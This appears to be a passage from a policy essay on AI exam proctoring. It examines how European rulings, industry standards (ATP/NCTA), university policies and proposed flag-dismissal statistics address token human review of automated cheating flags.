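Most European rulings on proctoring have concerned privacy more than the quality of the review. Courts in Amsterdam allowed the University of Amsterdam to use Proctorio in 2020, and again on appeal in 2021, despite objections from student councils. Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 in 2021 over its use of Respondus, objecting in part to how the university handled biometric data and what it told students. The university challenged the fine in court. In December 2022 a court in Montreuil, near Paris, suspended a distance-learning institute's use of TestWe software because it doubted that collecting so much data about students was lawful.

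Portugal's data protection authority came closest to addressing token human review, in a 2021 decision on a university's use of Respondus. Instructors were supposed to make the final decision, but the authority objected that without guidance on interpreting the software's scores, they might routinely confirm them. It therefore treated the lack of guidance as a legal problem without first requiring a wrongful accusation.

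US students have less federal law to rely on. In *AI Proctoring* (Hastings Law Journal, 2023), Mita argued that the federal laws on student records and children's online data don't effectively protect students from AI surveillance. She wanted schools to pause AI proctoring until governments and schools could protect students' rights, and she proposed rules for vendors and a checklist for educators.

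Mita opens with the TikTok case, which she describes as a flag by an AI program. But a law that only required a person to check each flag might not have helped that student, because ProctorU's staff may already have checked her flag. The student needed a professor to look at the evidence before changing the grade.

### What the testing industry asks for

The industry's voluntary rules come mainly from the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) and the National College Testing Association (NCTA), which represents people who run test centres. Their 2015 guidance accepted record-and-review proctoring only if people reviewed all the videos and had been told what to look for.

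The current edition dates from fall 2024. NCTA calls it the first set of industry standards for online proctoring and sells it to non-members for $19.95. The draft was open for public comment from May 1 to June 30, 2024 (Crumpler, 2024, *NCTA-ATP Standards for Online Observation of Tests*), and the published text may differ from it in places. NCTA (2025) has since issued a second edition of its separate standards for test centres.

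The draft of ATP and NCTA's *Assessment Industry Standards and Best Practices for the Online Observation of Tests* loosens the 2015 condition for recorded exams. The organiser must keep the recording for a time so that somebody can review it "as needed". The reviewer, whom the draft calls an "auditor", may look at all or only part of the record.

The draft says organisers "shall" have a person review any negative outcome that AI recommends, which is a requirement. It says they "should" have a person validate data suggesting that an irregularity may have occurred, which is only a recommendation. A vendor could argue that its software only flags behaviour and never recommends an outcome, so its flags fall under the recommendation. On that reading, the draft would require no review until somebody proposed a penalty.

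Another clause requires organisers to have processes for human review of automated decisions. According to the accompanying note, the review can happen at the outset or when a candidate challenges the result, so Hanna might have to complain before anyone reviewed her case. The organiser must make the final decision, even if the vendor's staff do the review.

The instructor who accepts every flag could meet most of these requirements, because he is a person, he makes the final decision, and Hanna can appeal to another person. He would have more trouble meeting the recommendations, which include a written plan for handling incidents. Under that plan, somebody should review the video, the software's indicators and any reviewer's notes before deciding the outcome. The draft mentions barking dogs among the events the plan should cover.

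An instructor who reviews recordings might also fall short on training. The draft requires auditors to be qualified and trained, and its definition of an auditor seems broad enough to include such instructors. At California State University, Chico, instructors review the recordings, but training is optional. The draft's training topics for auditors include the vendor's technology, recognising irregularities and protecting personal data. They don't include the software's typical mistakes or automation bias, which would have been more useful to Duolingo's reviewers.

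The draft requires whoever supplies the auditors to monitor and audit their work. However, the results "may be, but are not required to be" shared with the exam organiser, so a university could pay for trained reviewers without ever learning how well they review.

Companies with a commercial interest in the standards helped write them. The draft's list of contributors includes staff of Proctorio, Honorlock, Examity and Meazure Learning, and one of the two final co-chairs ran another vendor, ProctorFree. Universities and exam bodies also took part, but the list includes no student organisation. The project started in 2018, and Questionmark's *New standards for best-practice proctoring* (2024), an interview with working-group member John Kleeman, gives the group's breadth as one reason consensus took so long. A broad consensus also tends to produce rules acceptable to every participant, including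 companies that sell AI-only proctoring.

These standards are voluntary, and vendors can't be certified against them. ATP and NCTA's *Operating Procedures for Development of Proctoring Standards* ruled out a certification standard from the start. A university can make the clauses binding on a vendor by writing them into its contract, and could also make the recommendation to validate every flag a requirement.

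In August 2021, before the standards came out, the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) published a voluntary pledge, partly in response to the senators' letter. The *Testing Industry Pledge Related to Online Proctoring Services* calls for protections to ensure that a final decision comes "after human involvement" and not solely from automation, but an instructor who accepts every flag would meet that requirement.

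The pledge is stronger on what candidates can see. Under it, an organiser that bases an adverse decision on a recording should share a copy with a candidate who challenges the decision, and organisers should keep recordings until the time for appeals has run out. But a footnote elsewhere in the pledge leaves access to recordings up to each organisation, and the pledge doesn't explain how to reconcile the two provisions.

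A service's name may not show whether it meets any of these rules. ProProctor (2023), a candidate guide to the testing company Prometric's remote exams, describes ProProctor AI as fully automated, with no live agents. It adds that the exam's sponsor may call the service "Record and Review". Candidates can't tell from that name whether anyone will review the recording, or who would do so.

A vendor that recommends human oversight may still leave it to the customer. Proctorio's *What Assessment Organizations Can Learn from ATP AI Governance Report* recommends considering human oversight from the beginning, but customers who use the company's automated service have to provide it themselves.

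### What universities add

University policies can be more specific than laws or industry standards because a university knows who its reviewers are. The policies differ on who must watch the recording, what counts as evidence, and what happens if the student disagrees.

Chico asks the instructor to review the complete attempt and not to rely on a flag alone, so an instructor who plays no clips breaks the policy. This is the clearest university rule on how much to watch, but it depends on the instructor's good faith, because if he gives Hanna a zero and she accepts it, nobody may ever ask whether he watched the full hour.

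The University of Iowa made central review the default, which makes it much more likely that somebody looks at the flags. That person can still accept too many of them, as Duolingo's reviewers did even though reviewing was their job.

At the Open Universiteit, an invigilator assesses the recording, examiners decide whether there was fraud, and the student can appeal. If an invigilator accepted every flag, the examiners would have a chance to notice. But this protects students only if the examiners watch the recording themselves. If they read only the invigilator's report, they may defer to the invigilator as readily as an instructor defers to the software.

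Even under a ban on relying on a flag "alone", Hanna's instructor could count the glance in the recording as a second piece of evidence. A better policy would require corroborating evidence. For serious penalties, a university could adopt the State Bar of California's "clear and convincing" standard.

Students also need to see the recording before they answer the accusation. The Erasmus student who had to explain footage she hadn't seen could not give a useful answer. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, students can request a copy of their personal data, including video of themselves. But the university normally has a month to respond, and a misconduct meeting may take place sooner. Universities would solve this by sending the clip with the accusation and starting the response deadline when the student receives it.

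### What stricter rules cost

Requiring independent evidence would let more cheats go. The invented exam used earlier, with 10,000 candidates and 200 cheats, shows how many.

| What the university requires before a penalty | Cheats penalised | Honest candidates penalised | Cheats who escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag | 160 | 980 | 40 |
| A recording that shows the candidate looking down | 160 | 680 | 40 |
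| A recording that shows a phone in the candidate's hands | 48 | 1 | 152 |

Requiring a visible phone as evidence would let 112 of the flagged cheats go, but it would spare 679 honest people. Under the looser rule, about six honest people are punished for each extra cheat caught, and few universities would openly defend that. The looser rule would compare better if cheating were more common or the software flagged fewer honest students, and a real policy would accept more kinds of evidence than a phone. Still, a university that chooses the stricter rule should admit that it will miss some cheats and find other ways to prevent cheating, such as changing the exam.

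The time review takes depends on whether staff must watch every recording or only the flagged ones. If a university had 329,013 proctored assessments, the number counted at Boulder, and they averaged half an hour, watching them all in full would take about 90 full-time staff. Watching only the flagged ones would take 18 if the software flagged one in five. If the university bought the review from a vendor, students would pay about $1.2 million more at Oklahoma State's fee for Record+ than at Ohio University's fee for automated Proctorio.

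Instructors would spend far less time on review if a full viewing were required only before an accusation. An instructor who wanted to accuse four students after a one-hour exam would have to watch only four hours of video. This rule would protect honest students from unchecked flags almost as well as a duty to review everything. But it wouldn't catch more cheating, and it might discourage instructors from pursuing students they suspect. Iowa's auditors, who worried about undetected misconduct, would have found it too weak.

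Some exam bodies have hardly any staff to spare. The professional body SCTE moved all its certification exams to automated remote proctoring in July 2025, partly to "reduce strain on SCTE volunteers", according to its *Proctoring and Exam Policy Update* (2025). If a rule required volunteers to watch every recording, a body like this might have to raise its fees, send candidates back to test centres or drop supervision. A rule that required them to watch a recording only before penalising a candidate would be easier to meet.

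### Publishing how many flags people dismiss

All of these rules are hard to enforce because outsiders can't see whether the review took place. EFF has proposed that vendors publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage, which would partly solve this. In California, these figures would have shown whether ExamSoft's proctors had forwarded every flag or removed false ones before the State Bar counted 3,190.

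Both of EFF's numbers are necessary. Suppose two universities each receive 1,000 flagged sessions and uphold 50. At the first, reviewers watch all 1,000 and dismiss 950. At the second, they watch 110 and dismiss 60. Both could truthfully report that 95% of flagged sessions led to no action, even though the second never reviewed 890 of them.

Vendors would need common definitions, including one for what counts as a review. ProctorU never explained what it counted as a review in its 11% figure. A useful report would give separate counts of sessions and flags, the median viewing time, and the number of findings overturned on appeal. Universities would have to supply the appeal results, since vendors don't know them.

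Even good definitions wouldn't show whether reviewers had made the right decisions, for the same reason that Duolingo's 90% agreement figure didn't. Vendors could also publish how many planted false flags their reviewers reject, as Duolingo did for copy-typing. That figure would be much harder to improve by rushing reviews.

Publishing these figures has some risks. Students who learned that instructors at their university watch one recording in ten might be more willing to cheat, so it would be safer to publish totals for each vendor than rates for each course. Vendors might also make their software less sensitive to improve their dismissal figures, which would result in fewer honest students being flagged but more cheating being missed.

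The industry already accepts parts of the idea. Under ATP's pledge, the vendor and the exam organiser agree in writing on the data and metrics the vendor will report to the organiser. The pledge also encourages vendors to undergo independent security audits and show candidates a summary of the results. Vendors could share review statistics in the same way. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require vendors of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use. Dismissed flags would be an obvious thing to count, but the Act doesn't require vendors to publish the totals.
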